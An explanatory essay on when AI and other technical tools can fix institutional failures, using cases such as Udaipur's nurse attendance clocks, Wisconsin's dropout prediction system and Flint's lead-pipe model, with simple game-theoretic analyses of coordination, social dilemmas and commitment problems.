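# When AI is proposed to solve failures of coordination or political will

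## What a technical fix is and why institutions get stuck

Governments and other organisations often turn to a new tool, lately an AI system, for a problem that many earlier attempts failed to solve. Such tools have been proposed for the Pentagon's accounts, public contracting in Albania and the sharing of secrets among intelligence agencies, for example. Some of these problems persist because the people in charge lack information or skill, and a better tool helps. Others persist because somebody benefits from them, or because nobody with authority wants to accept the drawbacks of change. In those cases, a tool can work as designed without solving the problem. Engineers and social scientists have argued since the 1960s about how to tell the two kinds apart, mostly under the name "technological fix".

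A trial in Udaipur, a district of the Indian state of Rajasthan, is a small example, described in Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster's *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008). A 2003 survey found the rural public clinics there closed for 56 per cent of their regular hours, usually because the nurse had not come. A charity, Seva Mandir, then put tamper-proof time-stamping machines into some of the clinics, and the district health administration promised to dock the pay of nurses who missed more than half of the monitored time. At first this worked. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by a research network that runs randomised trials, puts attendance on monitored days at 59 per cent in clinics with a single nurse, against 30 per cent in comparison clinics. Six months later the gap was 3 percentage points. Nurses had broken machines, administrators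 were excusing every absence, and after sixteen months the gain had disappeared.

The administration knew who was missing and had the power to cut their pay. A sturdier clock would have recorded the same absences for longer. Could anyone have seen this before installing the first machine? And how can one avoid the opposite mistake of concluding from Udaipur that tools never help with such problems?

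### Weinberg's technological fix

The idea of a technological fix is older than the term. Howard Scott, who led the interwar Technocracy movement, often told audiences about streetcar passengers who rode on crowded outside platforms and fell off. In his story, laws, policing and public education had little effect, so engineers built cars without platforms. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, traces the story through decades of the movement's speeches and postcards. The fix is appealing because it took one decision by a few designers and didn't require passengers to become more careful.

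Alvin Weinberg, a reactor physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term in 1965, according to Johnston's other study, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018). In his classic 1966 essay, *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg asked whether engineers could find devices that would remove a social problem without changing people's attitudes, or at least alter the problem enough to make it easier to solve. So a technical fix is a tool meant to solve a social problem without first changing people's motives or institutions.

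Weinberg preferred such fixes because they require far fewer decisions. In his account, a social problem exists because many people individually behave in ways that harm society, so solving it means persuading all of them to behave differently. He called this work "social engineering" and counted laws, moral appeals and schooling among its methods. By comparison, he wrote, mobilising the Manhattan Project was simple once President Roosevelt had resolved to pursue atomic energy. A longer lecture version, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), adds that success in engineering is easy to recognise, since anyone can tell whether a hydrogen bomb has gone off, but nobody can say when a city has been renewed enough.

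Weinberg's examples work in different ways. The intrauterine device requires less motivation than the pill because a woman decides once instead of every day. Safer cars, an idea he took from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, prevent injuries even if people drive as badly as before. Mass production made goods so plentiful that conflict over how to distribute them became much less intense. He expected nuclear desalination to ease conflict over water in the same way, because an aqueduct supplies one region by taking from another, while water from the sea "deprives no one of his share". His boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had made large wars too dangerous to start, even though the motives for war remained.

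Some of these examples have held up better than others. He foresaw a string of huge nuclear desalting plants on the world's dry coasts within ten to twenty years, but nobody built them. He was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He described fixes as "incomplete and metastable", liable to replace one social problem with another, and he granted his critics that technology "will never replace social engineering". He claimed that it gives reformers more options and more time. The historian Thomas Hughes, whom Johnston quotes, was harsher: "most technological fixes leave us in a fix."

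### Solutionism, amplification and the reply

The best-known recent critique of this way of thinking is *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), in which the writer Evgeny Morozov named it "solutionism", the habit of recasting politics, public health or policing as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". In an interview with the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, he explained how the habit spreads. Once sensors and smartphones are everywhere, inefficiency and ambiguity begin to look like defects because people now have tools to fix them. Weinberg had noticed the same effect and welcomed it. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available to end it.

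Morozov also objects that technical fixes can put the burden on individuals. An app that helps people stop smoking, for example, regulates the smoker and leaves the industry alone. Schüll pressed him on this, because Morozov himself locks his phone and internet cable in a safe with a timer so that he can write. He conceded that the safe does nothing about the companies that made it necessary, but said it is how he gets his work done. Many fixes similarly help individuals without addressing the source of the problem. He also admitted relying on the manifestos of technology enthusiasts and not spending time with users. His critique is therefore a good warning about how people frame problems, but weak evidence of how often fixes fail.

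MacQuillan's *Public policymaking* applies this criticism to AI in government. It argues that AI cannot address the structural causes of policy failure and offers a "performative" fix that hides them. Part of the argument is that the models are unreliable, and that part weakens as models improve. The rest does not depend on model quality, because even a perfectly accurate system for flagging suspect benefit claims would not change the benefit rules or the people who write them.

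Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who co-founded Microsoft's research laboratory in India in 2005, reached a similar view from his work there. In a column for *Communications of the ACM*, *On Turbocharged, Heat-Seeking, Robotic Fishing Poles*, he counted about fifty of the lab's projects that applied digital technology to poverty. A few had lasting effects, but the vast majority never got past the pilot stage. In an interview with Hindi (2026), *Are we doomed by AI?*, he attributed this to a lack of training, dysfunctional or corrupt organisations, and leaders who did not care about their constituents. More generally, he argued in *Boston Review* (2010) that technology is "only a magnifier of human intent and capacity". Good organisations get more done with it, corrupt ones remain corrupt, and gaps between rich and poor tend to widen because the well-off have more capacity to magnify.

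Fifty projects from one laboratory cannot establish a law, and respondents in the same *Boston Review* forum found exceptions. One pointed out that most projects in Silicon Valley also fail, and that a few large successes can justify the rest. Another noted that services that spread price information reduce market failures whether or not a well-meaning government or charity backs them. The sharpest objection came from Pedro Ferreira, a reader of Toyama's blog, who asked whose intent a tool magnifies when the people in a system want different things. If it strengthens one side, it may change what the system as a whole does. Toyama had already granted Ferreira that technology aimed at the poorest can help them as long as the institutions it magnifies are progressive, but that does not answer Ferreira's question.

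Others reject the premise that social problems resist technology. Lights, in *Technology is the only thing that has ever reduced poverty*, credits technology, rather than moral progress or political reform, with every major gain in human wellbeing, from longer lives to rarer famines. Vaccines and mechanised farming are strong evidence against the view that fixes always disappoint. But her universal claim goes too far, since somebody has to pay for vaccines and deliver them. Newberry's *Technological Fix* summarises a more modest defence, which the sociologist Amitai Etzioni made in 1968. When critics said that brighter street lighting merely moved crime elsewhere, Etzioni replied that they had no data. He thought the real choice was often between treating symptoms and treating nothing.

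The most useful middle position belongs to Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who tried to say when a fix will work. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out the three conditions from their article in *Nature*:

- The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution.
- People must be able to judge its effects by clear and fairly uncontroversial criteria.
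- Research must be improving a standard technical core that already exists.

Vaccines meet all three conditions, so they work even in what the two authors call a "notoriously dysfunctional" American health system. A century of research on teaching reading, which meets none of the conditions, has produced no dominant method. The Udaipur clock was a poor candidate from the start under the first condition, because it only recorded absence. The pay cut was the part of the scheme that brought nurses to work, and administrators still controlled it.

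### Five reasons a known problem goes unsolved

Toyama's "intent" and "capacity" are broad categories, so it helps to divide them further. A problem that everybody knows about can persist for any of five reasons.

The simplest reason institutions get stuck is missing information. Suppose a family's water bill doubles because of a leak that nobody can find. The family would readily pay a plumber if it knew where to dig, so a leak detector nearly solves the problem.

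An institution lacks capacity when it does not have enough staff, money, skill or legal authority to carry out a decision. In *Geek Heresy*, Toyama describes a school in Bangalore that wanted its pupils to use its computers but left the machines locked in cabinets because the teachers did not know what to do with them. Tools can supply some kinds of capacity. An AI system that can plan lessons and tutor pupils would fill more of that school's gap than computers alone did. But software cannot give a clerk the legal authority to sign an order.

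In a coordination problem, everyone would gain by acting alike, and nobody gains by acting differently once the others have settled on an action. Suppose twenty relatives all dislike the messaging app they use for the family chat. Each would switch to a better one if the others did, but nobody wants to switch alone, so they all stay. One message naming the new app and a date may be enough to move them.

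Conflicting interests are harder to fix. Suppose three siblings inherit a house, and one wants to live in it while the others want to sell. This is a distributive conflict, a dispute over who gains and who loses. Better information about the total, such as a precise valuation of the house, does not settle it. Interests can also conflict when a deal would benefit everyone, and the remedy then depends on the structure of the payoffs.

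Finally, the will to act may be missing. A manager knows that a salesman bullies his colleagues, agrees that he should go and has the authority to dismiss him, but keeps him because he brings in the largest client. Political will is the readiness of those with authority to accept the consequences of acting, and what they do is better evidence of it than what they announce. The Udaipur administration announced pay cuts and suspensions, but when the nurses pushed back, it excused their absences.

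### Technical and political bottlenecks

One way to sort these obstacles is to imagine that a free tool that was never wrong arrived tomorrow, while everyone's incentives stayed the same. An obstacle is a technical bottleneck if the tool would remove it, and a political bottleneck if it would remain because the people able to act still would not. The leak is technical and the siblings' quarrel is political. The school's problem could be either. If the teachers merely lack a skill, a tool that supplies it would solve the problem, but it would not if the head teacher prefers to keep the computers locked up so that nobody can break them.

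Most real problems contain both kinds, because solving them takes several people and several steps, and each step can fail for its own reason. One obstacle can also hide another. Until somebody records attendance, a supervisor who does not know that nurses are absent looks just like one who does not care. The clocks in Udaipur removed that doubt and revealed a reluctance to act. J-PAL reports that even in the months when more nurses came to work, the number of patients did not rise, and that on average fewer than one patient was in a clinic at any given time. Most people who needed care had long since switched to private providers and traditional healers.

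So the useful question is usually which obstacle is the binding constraint, the one whose removal would improve the outcome most at present, rather than whether a problem is "really" technical or political. According to the reply in *Boston Review*, mobile phones raise farmers' earnings when market information is the missing piece and the farmers already have water, fertile soil and safe roads to market. Where the road is unsafe, a better phone changes little. Toyama's own best project, Digital Green, uses locally made videos to teach farming methods, and it persuaded farmers ten times as cost-effectively as ordinary agricultural advice did. But the number of organisations already doing good advisory work limited its spread, and more cameras would not have increased that number.

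The binding constraint can also differ between two places that use nearly the same device. Seva Mandir gave tamper-proof cameras to teachers in village schools that it ran. Innovations for Poverty Action explains that Seva Mandir had enough control there to pay teachers for the days the cameras recorded. In the government clinics, it could record attendance, but pay was up to officials who had to keep working with the nurses afterwards.

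Diagnosis therefore starts by tracing the chain from information to action and finding the step where it breaks. The next task is to identify what kind of conflict, if any, keeps that step broken. The last task, before anyone builds a tool, is to test the diagnosis against evidence, such as what happened the last time the people in charge had the information they now say they need.

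## Finding the step that fails between information and action

The first step is to write out the chain from information to action, which has five links: the data, a tool's prediction from the data, a named person's decision, the action that follows, and the result. For a school trying to keep pupils from dropping out, the data are attendance and test records, and the prediction is a risk score. A counsellor decides which pupils to help, a tutor works with them, and the result is whether they graduate.

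Imagining the perfect tool again at each step helps to find the one that fails. For example, the counsellor might be given a perfectly accurate list of the pupils who will drop out. If she would then offer the tutoring places to different pupils, poor prediction is part of the problem. If she would do exactly what she does now, perhaps because the school has no tutors, the failure is at a later step.

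The decision link needs a person's name because a department can hold information for years without it being anyone's job to use it. In *Can government deliver without AI?*, Tugendhat writes that in his work as a British MP, more than a thousand families a year tell him about their children's school buses, some of which arrive overfilled or not at all. The county council knows where the children live and which schools they attend, and it licenses the routes. He concludes that problems like this persist because nobody did anything with the information and nobody was in charge. He still proposes AI to connect the records, which would help only if an official with the power to add a bus is waiting for a map of the overcrowded routes.

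### A dropout warning system in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. More than half of American public schools had a similar system by 2015, but there was little evidence that they worked. In one randomised trial across 73 schools, chronic absence fell slightly after a year and no other measured outcome changed. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) is the first large study of these systems' long-term effects, based on nearly a decade of the state's data.

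The department trained new models every year on earlier cohorts, using more than 40 facts about each pupil, such as test scores, family income, race and the size of the school. The software labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk, with about 11 per cent in the high-risk group. School staff could look up the labels on a website, and counsellors mostly used them to sort pupils entering ninth grade. The department advised schools to start with the high-risk group but did not require it.

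The predictions were good. Among roughly 215,000 pupils, 97 per cent of the low-risk group graduated on time, against 83 per cent of the moderate group and just under 70 per cent of the high-risk group. Given one pupil who graduated and one who did not, the scores ranked the two correctly about four times in five. The scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating, which does little harm when a school only needs a ranking. But they did so more for White pupils, so a school working down the list would have reached a White pupil before an equally at-risk non-White pupil. The state had built the system partly to narrow the gap between these two groups.

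To measure the effect on graduation, the study compared pupils just either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These pupils are nearly identical except for the label, so a gap in their later graduation rates is probably due to what schools did with it. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 5 percentage points or so, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12, so the study leaves open whether the labels worked. A true gain of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The method also covers only pupils near the line, and would miss any benefit from a counsellor who used the scores to help pupils on both sides of it.

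Staff in about two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year, so the scores did reach people who could act. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on a score, and nobody systematically recorded the help that pupils received, so what happened next is mostly unknown. Even perfectly accurate scores would have reached counsellors without that guidance.

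The researchers also trained a simpler model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as average maths scores and local income. Of the 11 per cent of pupils it ranked as most at risk, 68 per cent graduated on time, compared with 61 per cent for a model that also used facts about individual pupils. Perdomo and colleagues argue that helping the pupils on either list would produce the same number of extra graduates if help adds about 5 percentage points to the chances of any pupil who is not already almost certain to graduate.

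The simple model does so well because Wisconsin's school districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Five of more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and over 90 per cent of the pupils in those five qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Targeting schools instead of pupils also allows remedies that can't be given to one pupil at a time, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this makes the school-level approach much easier to act on.

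The argument depends on help adding the same number of points for everyone. If help instead prevented half of the dropouts that would otherwise occur, using the individual list would prevent about a fifth more than using the school list, because 39 in every hundred pupils on the individual list would drop out without help, compared with 32 on the school list. The school list also overlooks struggling pupils in good schools, and the researchers warn against applying their result to places as different as New York City.

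They conclude that the main bottleneck is finding help that reliably changes pupils' lives, rather than deciding whom to help. The first half of that conclusion is harder to establish than the second, because without records of the help, nobody can tell whether tutoring and counselling failed or never took place.

### What a perfect prediction is worth

A small calculation shows how the links combine. Suppose a school has more at-risk pupils than its 50 tutoring places can take, and tutoring prevents half of the at-risk pupils it reaches from dropping out. Half of the places currently go to at-risk pupils, and the rest go to pupils who would have graduated anyway.

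| Situation | Places | At-risk pupils reached | Pupils saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current predictor | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Current predictor, twice the places | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Perfect prediction, but tutoring does not work | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The number of pupils saved is the number of tutoring places, times the share that go to at-risk pupils, times the share of those pupils whom tutoring saves. If any of these numbers is zero, improving the others saves no one, so it is worth checking every step even after finding a weak one.

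Perfect prediction is worth as much here as 50 extra places, so the school should not pay more for it than those places would cost. This slightly overstates the value of the extra places, because the next 50 pupils on the list would usually be at lower risk than the first 50. A real improvement in prediction would be smaller. If a better model raised the share of places going to at-risk pupils from 50 to 60 per cent, it would reach five more of them, the same number as ten extra places would. The school gains less from better prediction when it has fewer places to give. With only ten places, the same improvement would reach one more at-risk pupil, as would two extra places.

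### Better prediction or more places

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, puts this comparison in general form. A planner can help at most a share α of a population, and the benefit differs from person to person. The planner predicts each person's benefit from the available records and helps those with the highest predictions. From there the planner can either add places, which raises α, or improve the predictions. The prediction-access ratio compares the two:

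prediction-access ratio = gain from slightly more places ÷ gain from slightly better prediction

A high ratio favours access, despite its name. If the ratio is 5, adding places is the better use of money as long as it costs less than five times as much as improving prediction.

To calculate the ratio, Perdomo assumes that benefits follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and that the predictor explains a share γ² of their variance. The total benefit per head of population is then

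V = αμ + γσφ(z)

where z is the cutoff, in standard deviations, that leaves a share α of people above it, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. The term αμ is what the planner would achieve by handing out places in a lottery, and the rest is what prediction adds. Raising α slightly increases V at the rate μ + γσz. Raising γ slightly increases it at the rate σφ(z), which is close to σzα when places are scarce. Dividing one by the other gives about γ/α if the average benefit is small compared with the spread, and more than that otherwise.

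For example, suppose a predictor explains 4 per cent of the variance, so γ is 0.2, and there is room to help 2 per cent of people. The ratio is then about 10, so helping one more percentage point of people does roughly ten times as much good as raising γ by 0.01.

The ratio alone doesn't settle the choice, because the two steps differ in size. Going from 2 to 3 per cent of people increases the number of places by 50 per cent, while going from 0.20 to 0.21 increases γ by 5 per cent. When the average benefit is small, doubling the places and doubling γ do about equally well, as in the tutoring example. Which step is better therefore depends on what each one costs.

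For yes-or-no outcomes such as graduating, Perdomo finds an even higher ratio. When places are very scarce, the ratio exceeds 1 however good the predictor is. In that case, Perdomo advises adding places until there are about as many as people who would benefit, and only then improving the predictor.

These results apply to help that benefits most people who receive it, not to something like an invasive medical test, where a good prediction also spares people harm. Perdomo also assumes that the planner knows the costs. With records on hundreds of thousands of people, a cleverer algorithm adds little, and the usual way to predict better is to measure more about each person, which costs money and reduces their privacy. An AI system that only reanalyses the same data would therefore add little, but one that could cheaply read case notes that nobody had turned into data would bring in new information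 and might well be worth buying.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) uses a different goal. Its planner can screen a share α of the population and wants to reach as many as possible of the worst-off share β, for instance the poorest 5 per cent. The paper calls prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because a little accuracy helps a lot when the planner is choosing blindly, and the last bit of accuracy helps when predictions are nearly perfect and there are exactly enough places. In between, the ratio of the gain from slightly expanding screening to the gain from slightly improving prediction is at least 1 if the predictor explains between 15 and 85 per cent of the variance and α is no larger than β. Most real programmes are in that range.

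They tested this on German records covering about 274,000 jobseekers. Their model explained 15 per cent of the variance in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15 per cent of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the legal threshold for long-term unemployment. Screening a tenth of jobseekers would have caught 28 per cent of those cases, and screening a quarter would have caught 56 per cent. To catch three-quarters, an employment office would have had to screen about 40 per cent of jobseekers.

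The researchers then replaced their model with a decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper. It found between 1 and 8 per cent fewer of the worst-off, a gap that an office could close by screening somewhat more people. This comparison measures only how well each method finds people. Whether the advice or training they then receive gets them a job is a later step.

### Flint's lead pipes

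In Flint, Michigan, prediction really was the missing step, at least at first. In 2014 a state-appointed manager switched the city's water supply to the Flint River to save money. Officials failed to treat the water properly, and it corroded the service lines, the pipes that join homes to the water main, so lead got into the drinking water. The state and federal governments eventually provided more than $125 million to replace the pipes, but nobody knew which homes had lead ones. Digging up a single line cost thousands of dollars, and the city's records, which included over 100,000 index cards, were unreliable.

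*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that university researchers built to help find lead pipes. Early crews had dug only where they expected lead, which gave a misleading picture of the city. The researchers therefore asked for cheap test holes, made with jets of water, at a wider sample of homes, and fed each result back into the model. A home's age, value and location were the best predictors, and the model was right 92 per cent of the time on homes held back for testing.

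The model seemed to work in 2017. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), reprinted from *The Atlantic*, reports that workers inspected 8,833 homes that year and replaced the pipes at 6,228 of them, a hit rate of 70 per cent. The model was only partly responsible for this. Abernethy and colleagues admit that it guided the test holes more than the choice of homes for replacement, which involved more politics and logistics.

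In 2018 the city gave the work to AECOM, a large engineering firm, which did not use the predictions. By mid-December its contractors had dug at 10,531 properties and found 1,567 pipes to replace, a hit rate of 15 per cent.

There were several reasons for the change:

- The handover was botched. AECOM signed its contract months late and never overlapped with the old team, and its project manager left five emails from one of the modellers unanswered.
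- The mayor, Karen Weaver, wanted work in every ward. According to the project manager, the city did not want to explain to a councillor why a district had none.
- Residents complained when crews did a neighbour's house and skipped theirs, so the city began digging at every house on selected blocks.
- Some test holes had missed lead, so the mayor insisted on full excavation.
- The project manager doubted that residents would trust a computer model's word that their pipes were safe.

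The 2017 team had worked in the areas with the most lead, so some decline was likely anyway. But the 2018 digs support the model's predictions. Between January and August, crews dug at 163 homes in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead, and found it at 156. In the Second Ward, where the model predicted little, they dug at 1,220 homes and found lead at 46.

Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, who helped build the model, calculated the cost of each replacement in *Getting the Lead Out* (2020). Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a pipe and $3,000 for digging up one that turned out to be safe. At a hit rate of r, each replacement costs an average of 5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1) dollars, which is about $6,300 at the 2017 hit rate and $22,000 at the 2018 rate.

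A perfect map of the lead pipes probably wouldn't have changed much in 2018. The city already had a good one, and a councillor whose ward had no lead would still have wanted crews there. Because of the city's choice, thousands of families learned for certain that their pipes were safe, but families with lead pipes waited longer.

Outside pressure changed the decision. The state said it would suspend payments, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged the city in court. An earlier lawsuit by NRDC, local residents and pastors had led to a 2017 settlement. According to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*, a February 2019 amendment to the settlement required the city to use a more efficient way of finding lead pipes. The city went back to the model, and Webb and colleagues report that hit rates nearly returned to their earlier level.

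The work still took far longer than planned. NBC Palm Springs' *Flint Replaces All Active Lead Water Lines After Decade-Long Effort* (2026) reports that the project was due to finish in 2020, but that year the city changed engineering firms and had trouble getting access to private property. Better predictions could not have secured the owners' consent. According to NRDC's *Legal Battle to Remove Flint's Lead Pipes is Officially Closed*, the plaintiffs went back to court six times in six years.

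In mid-2025, Flint completed the lead pipe replacements that the settlement required. Some lead pipes remained because the settlement left out vacant homes and let owners refuse, according to Inside Climate News' *Flint Completes Required Lead Pipe Replacements*. The city then dealt with roughly 500 further lines, finishing at the end of July 2026 (Carmody, 2026, *End of the Line*). Where owners did not consent, the city disconnected the pipes. The whole effort cost roughly $140 million, according to State of Michigan (2026).

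Over the decade, crews dug at nearly 32,000 addresses. They replaced more than 11,000 lead lines and found safe copper at nearly 19,000 homes. The model could have put the dangerous homes first, though it could not have prevented most of the digs, since the city ended up checking almost every home. The *Atlantic* article estimated that continuing the 2017 approach might have removed nearly all the remaining lead during 2018.

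## Working out what kind of conflict blocks the action

The next step after finding the decision that fails is to list everyone who has a say in it and what each of them would gain or lose from the proposed change. The most important people on the list are the veto players, whose consent the change requires. A change can benefit almost everyone and still fail because one veto player would lose by it.

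Suppose two agencies, A and B, hold files on the same fraud suspects, and their investigators would catch more suspects by sharing the files. Each director would gain 2 from this, in units that combine money, workload and reputation. But A's lawyer has to approve every transfer and would be blamed for a leak, while the directors would get the credit for a success.

| Player | Can block sharing? | Gain or loss |
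|---|---|---|
| Director of A | Yes | +2 |
| Director of B | Yes | +2 |
| Investigators | No | +1 |
| A's lawyer | Yes | −1 |

The gains far outweigh the loss, but the lawyer refuses. The remedy depends on what causes the loss of 1. If it is mostly hours spent checking files for protected details, software that finds those details would remove most of it. If it is fear of blame, the director could accept responsibility in writing, which needs no software. If the transfer is illegal, somebody has to change the law.

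Now suppose the lawyer has agreed and only the two directors are left. Each director's choice may depend on what they expect the other to do. Rough guesses at the payoffs are often enough to identify the kind of conflict, because it depends mainly on which option each director prefers.

### Mismatched formats and withheld files

In the easiest case, both directors want to share but have to choose a file format. Each agency gains 3 if the formats match and 0 if they don't. This is a coordination problem, because each agency does best by using the same format as the other. Neither director has any reason to mislead the other, so a phone call could settle it. A translation tool also solves it, because each agency then gains 3 whichever formats they use.

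The directors might still argue about who should switch. If converting the files costs 1, the agency that switches gets 2 and the other gets 3. But both prefer 2 to nothing, and a tool that converts the files for free would remove the reason to argue.

Sharing is much harder to achieve if an agency that shares lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other agency's by 3. If neither agency shares, each gets 1. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

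| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A withholds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a social dilemma. If B shares, A gets 4 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 1 by withholding and 0 by sharing. Either way, A gains 1 by withholding, and the same is true for B, so both withhold and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

One sign of a social dilemma is that each director would withhold even if sure that the other would share, as is the case here. Suppose instead that an agency got only 2 for withholding while the other shared. Each director would then share if sure of the other, and withhold if not. Game theorists call this a "stag hunt", after hunters who can catch a stag only together. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a study of why states fight when war harms both sides, the political scientist Fearon (1995) thinks that two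 states could easily solve such a problem by talking. A screen showing that the other agency's files had arrived might be enough for the two directors in a stag hunt, but it would not change their choices in a social dilemma.

A tool can also make sharing easier, for instance by redacting files and filling in the transfer forms. Suppose it raises an agency's payoff from sharing by 0.5. The agency then gets 3.5 instead of 3 if both share, and 0.5 instead of 0 if it shares alone. Withholding still gives it 4 if the other agency shares and 1 if the other withholds, so both agencies go on withholding. If the tool raises the payoff from sharing by 1.5, an agency gets 4.5 from sharing when the other shares and 1.5 when the other withholds. Both are more than it would get by withholding, so both agencies share.

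The agencies change their behaviour only once the tool saves them more than 1. A disappointing first version therefore doesn't prove that a better one would fail, because its saving may have fallen just short. But if 0.6 of the burden of 1 is clerical work and 0.4 is the influence an agency loses when it is no longer the only one with the files, even a perfect tool saves just 0.6, which is too little to change the agencies' behaviour.

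Making the shared files more useful doesn't have the same effect. Suppose better analysis raises the value of the other agency's files from 3 to 5. Each agency then gets 5 if both share, but 6 if it withholds while the other shares, so an agency still gains 1 by withholding. Each agency now loses 4 instead of 2 when they fail to cooperate. That might persuade a minister to step in, but it gives neither director a reason to share.

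### Detection and penalty

Suppose a minister orders the agencies to share and penalises those that don't. Let p be the chance that somebody notices a breach, and F the cost that the minister then imposes. An agency that withholds now expects 4 − pF if the other shares, against 3 for sharing. If the other withholds, it expects 1 − pF, against 0. In both cases sharing is better when

p × F > 1

The chance of detection must exceed 0.5 when F = 2 and 0.1 when F = 10. When F = 0, even perfect detection has no effect.

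The same monitoring software can be very useful in one place and useless in another. If F is 2 and the software raises p from 0.4 to 0.6, both agencies start to share. If the minister threatens a penalty of 4 but imposes it only one time in five, F averages 0.8, and no amount of monitoring will get the agencies to share. The nurses' clocks in Udaipur raised p, but administrators cut F to almost nothing by excusing the absences.

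False alarms weaken deterrence too. If an agency that shares still has a chance q of being wrongly penalised, the condition becomes (p − q) × F > 1. With a monitor that catches 90 per cent of breaches but also accuses half of the innocent, F would have to be above 2.5. Software that made fewer false accusations could therefore meet the condition without catching more breaches.

Lowering the cost of sharing can also work together with better monitoring. The tool that cut this cost by 0.5 achieved nothing alone, but it lowers the gain from withholding to 0.5, so with F = 2 the chance of detection only has to exceed 0.25.

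The agencies can also impose the penalty themselves, without a minister. Suppose that after a breach comes to light, both withhold for a year and then start sharing again. The offender gets 1 that year instead of 3, which amounts to an F of 2, so sharing holds up if the agencies notice more than half of all breaches. This only works if both expect to go on dealing with each other. In Fearon's counterexample, two gunslingers both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and the victim couldn't retaliate.

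### Why the parties don't simply make a deal

Each agency would be 2 better off if both shared, so one might expect the directors to sign an agreement. *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), by the economist Ronald Coase, gives the classic account of when such bargains succeed. It discusses a London confectioner who had used two large mortars and pestles for decades. A doctor moved in next door and, eight years later, built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen. The noise kept him from hearing his patients' chests, so he sued, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop.

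Coase pointed out that the two men could still have bargained. Suppose the machinery was worth £100 a year to the confectioner and cost the doctor £60. After winning in court, the doctor would have let the machines run for any payment above £60, and the confectioner would have paid up to £100. If the confectioner had won instead, the doctor would have offered at most £60 for silence, and the confectioner would have refused. The machines would have kept running either way, and the ruling would only have determined whether the confectioner had to pay the doctor.

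Other economists turned this argument into the "Coase theorem". In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) found dozens of statements of it, many of them inconsistent with one another. In the version he considers valid, rational people who can bargain at no cost will allocate resources efficiently, whoever holds the rights at the start. Medema stresses that Coase used costless bargaining as a convenient fiction to criticise other economists, and spent about two-thirds of his article on a world where bargaining is expensive.

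Coase listed the costs that the fiction leaves out. People have to find someone to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check whether the other side keeps to it. In a later essay, *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (1988), he adopted the economist Carl Dahlman's shorter list of "search and information costs, bargaining and decision costs, policing and enforcement costs".

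AI tools can lower many of these costs. They can search records for possible partners, draft an agreement, and compare what each side delivers with what it promised. Some proposals would also have AI agents bargain on people's behalf. If two agencies have no agreement because their lawyers would need a year to write one, faster drafting may be all they need.

In the social dilemma, however, each agency would still gain 1 by breaking the agreement after signing it. Monitoring can raise the chance of catching a breach, but somebody must also have the power to punish it. Coase's essay describes how commodity exchanges write detailed trading rules, settle disputes between members and bar people who break the rules. Access to the exchange is so valuable that the threat of being barred makes most traders comply. Cheaper monitoring would help such an exchange, but it would do little for one that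 could not expel anyone.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

The same bargaining could in principle fix bad government policy, because if a reform creates more than it destroys, the winners can compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Economists call the claim that they will do so the political Coase theorem. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that it fails because people with political power cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. If the doctor had broken a contract with the confectioner, the confectioner could have gone to court, but a group that makes a deal with its rulers often has no higher authority to appeal to if they break it.

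Suppose a reform gives A 16 and costs B 6, and B can veto it. A promises to pay B 8 afterwards, which would leave A with 8 and B with 2. But once the reform has gone through, A can break the promise and keep all 16, leaving B with a loss of 6. If B thinks A will pay with probability t, B expects to receive 8t and accepts only if 8t > 6, which means t must be above 0.75. Otherwise B vetoes the reform, and both lose a deal that would have made them better off.

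This is a commitment problem, though it is easy to mistake for a lack of information. B might have a perfect forecast of the reform's effects and still refuse. Better monitoring wouldn't help either, because B will know at once whether the money has arrived, so p is already 1. Breaking the promise gains A 8, so A needs to face a penalty above 8. Better drafting helps only if a court will enforce the document.

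Offering more money only partly solves the problem. If A promises 12, B needs to put the chance that A will keep the promise at only 0.5, but A then has more to gain by breaking it. Even if A promised the whole 16, B would refuse if it put that chance below 0.375.

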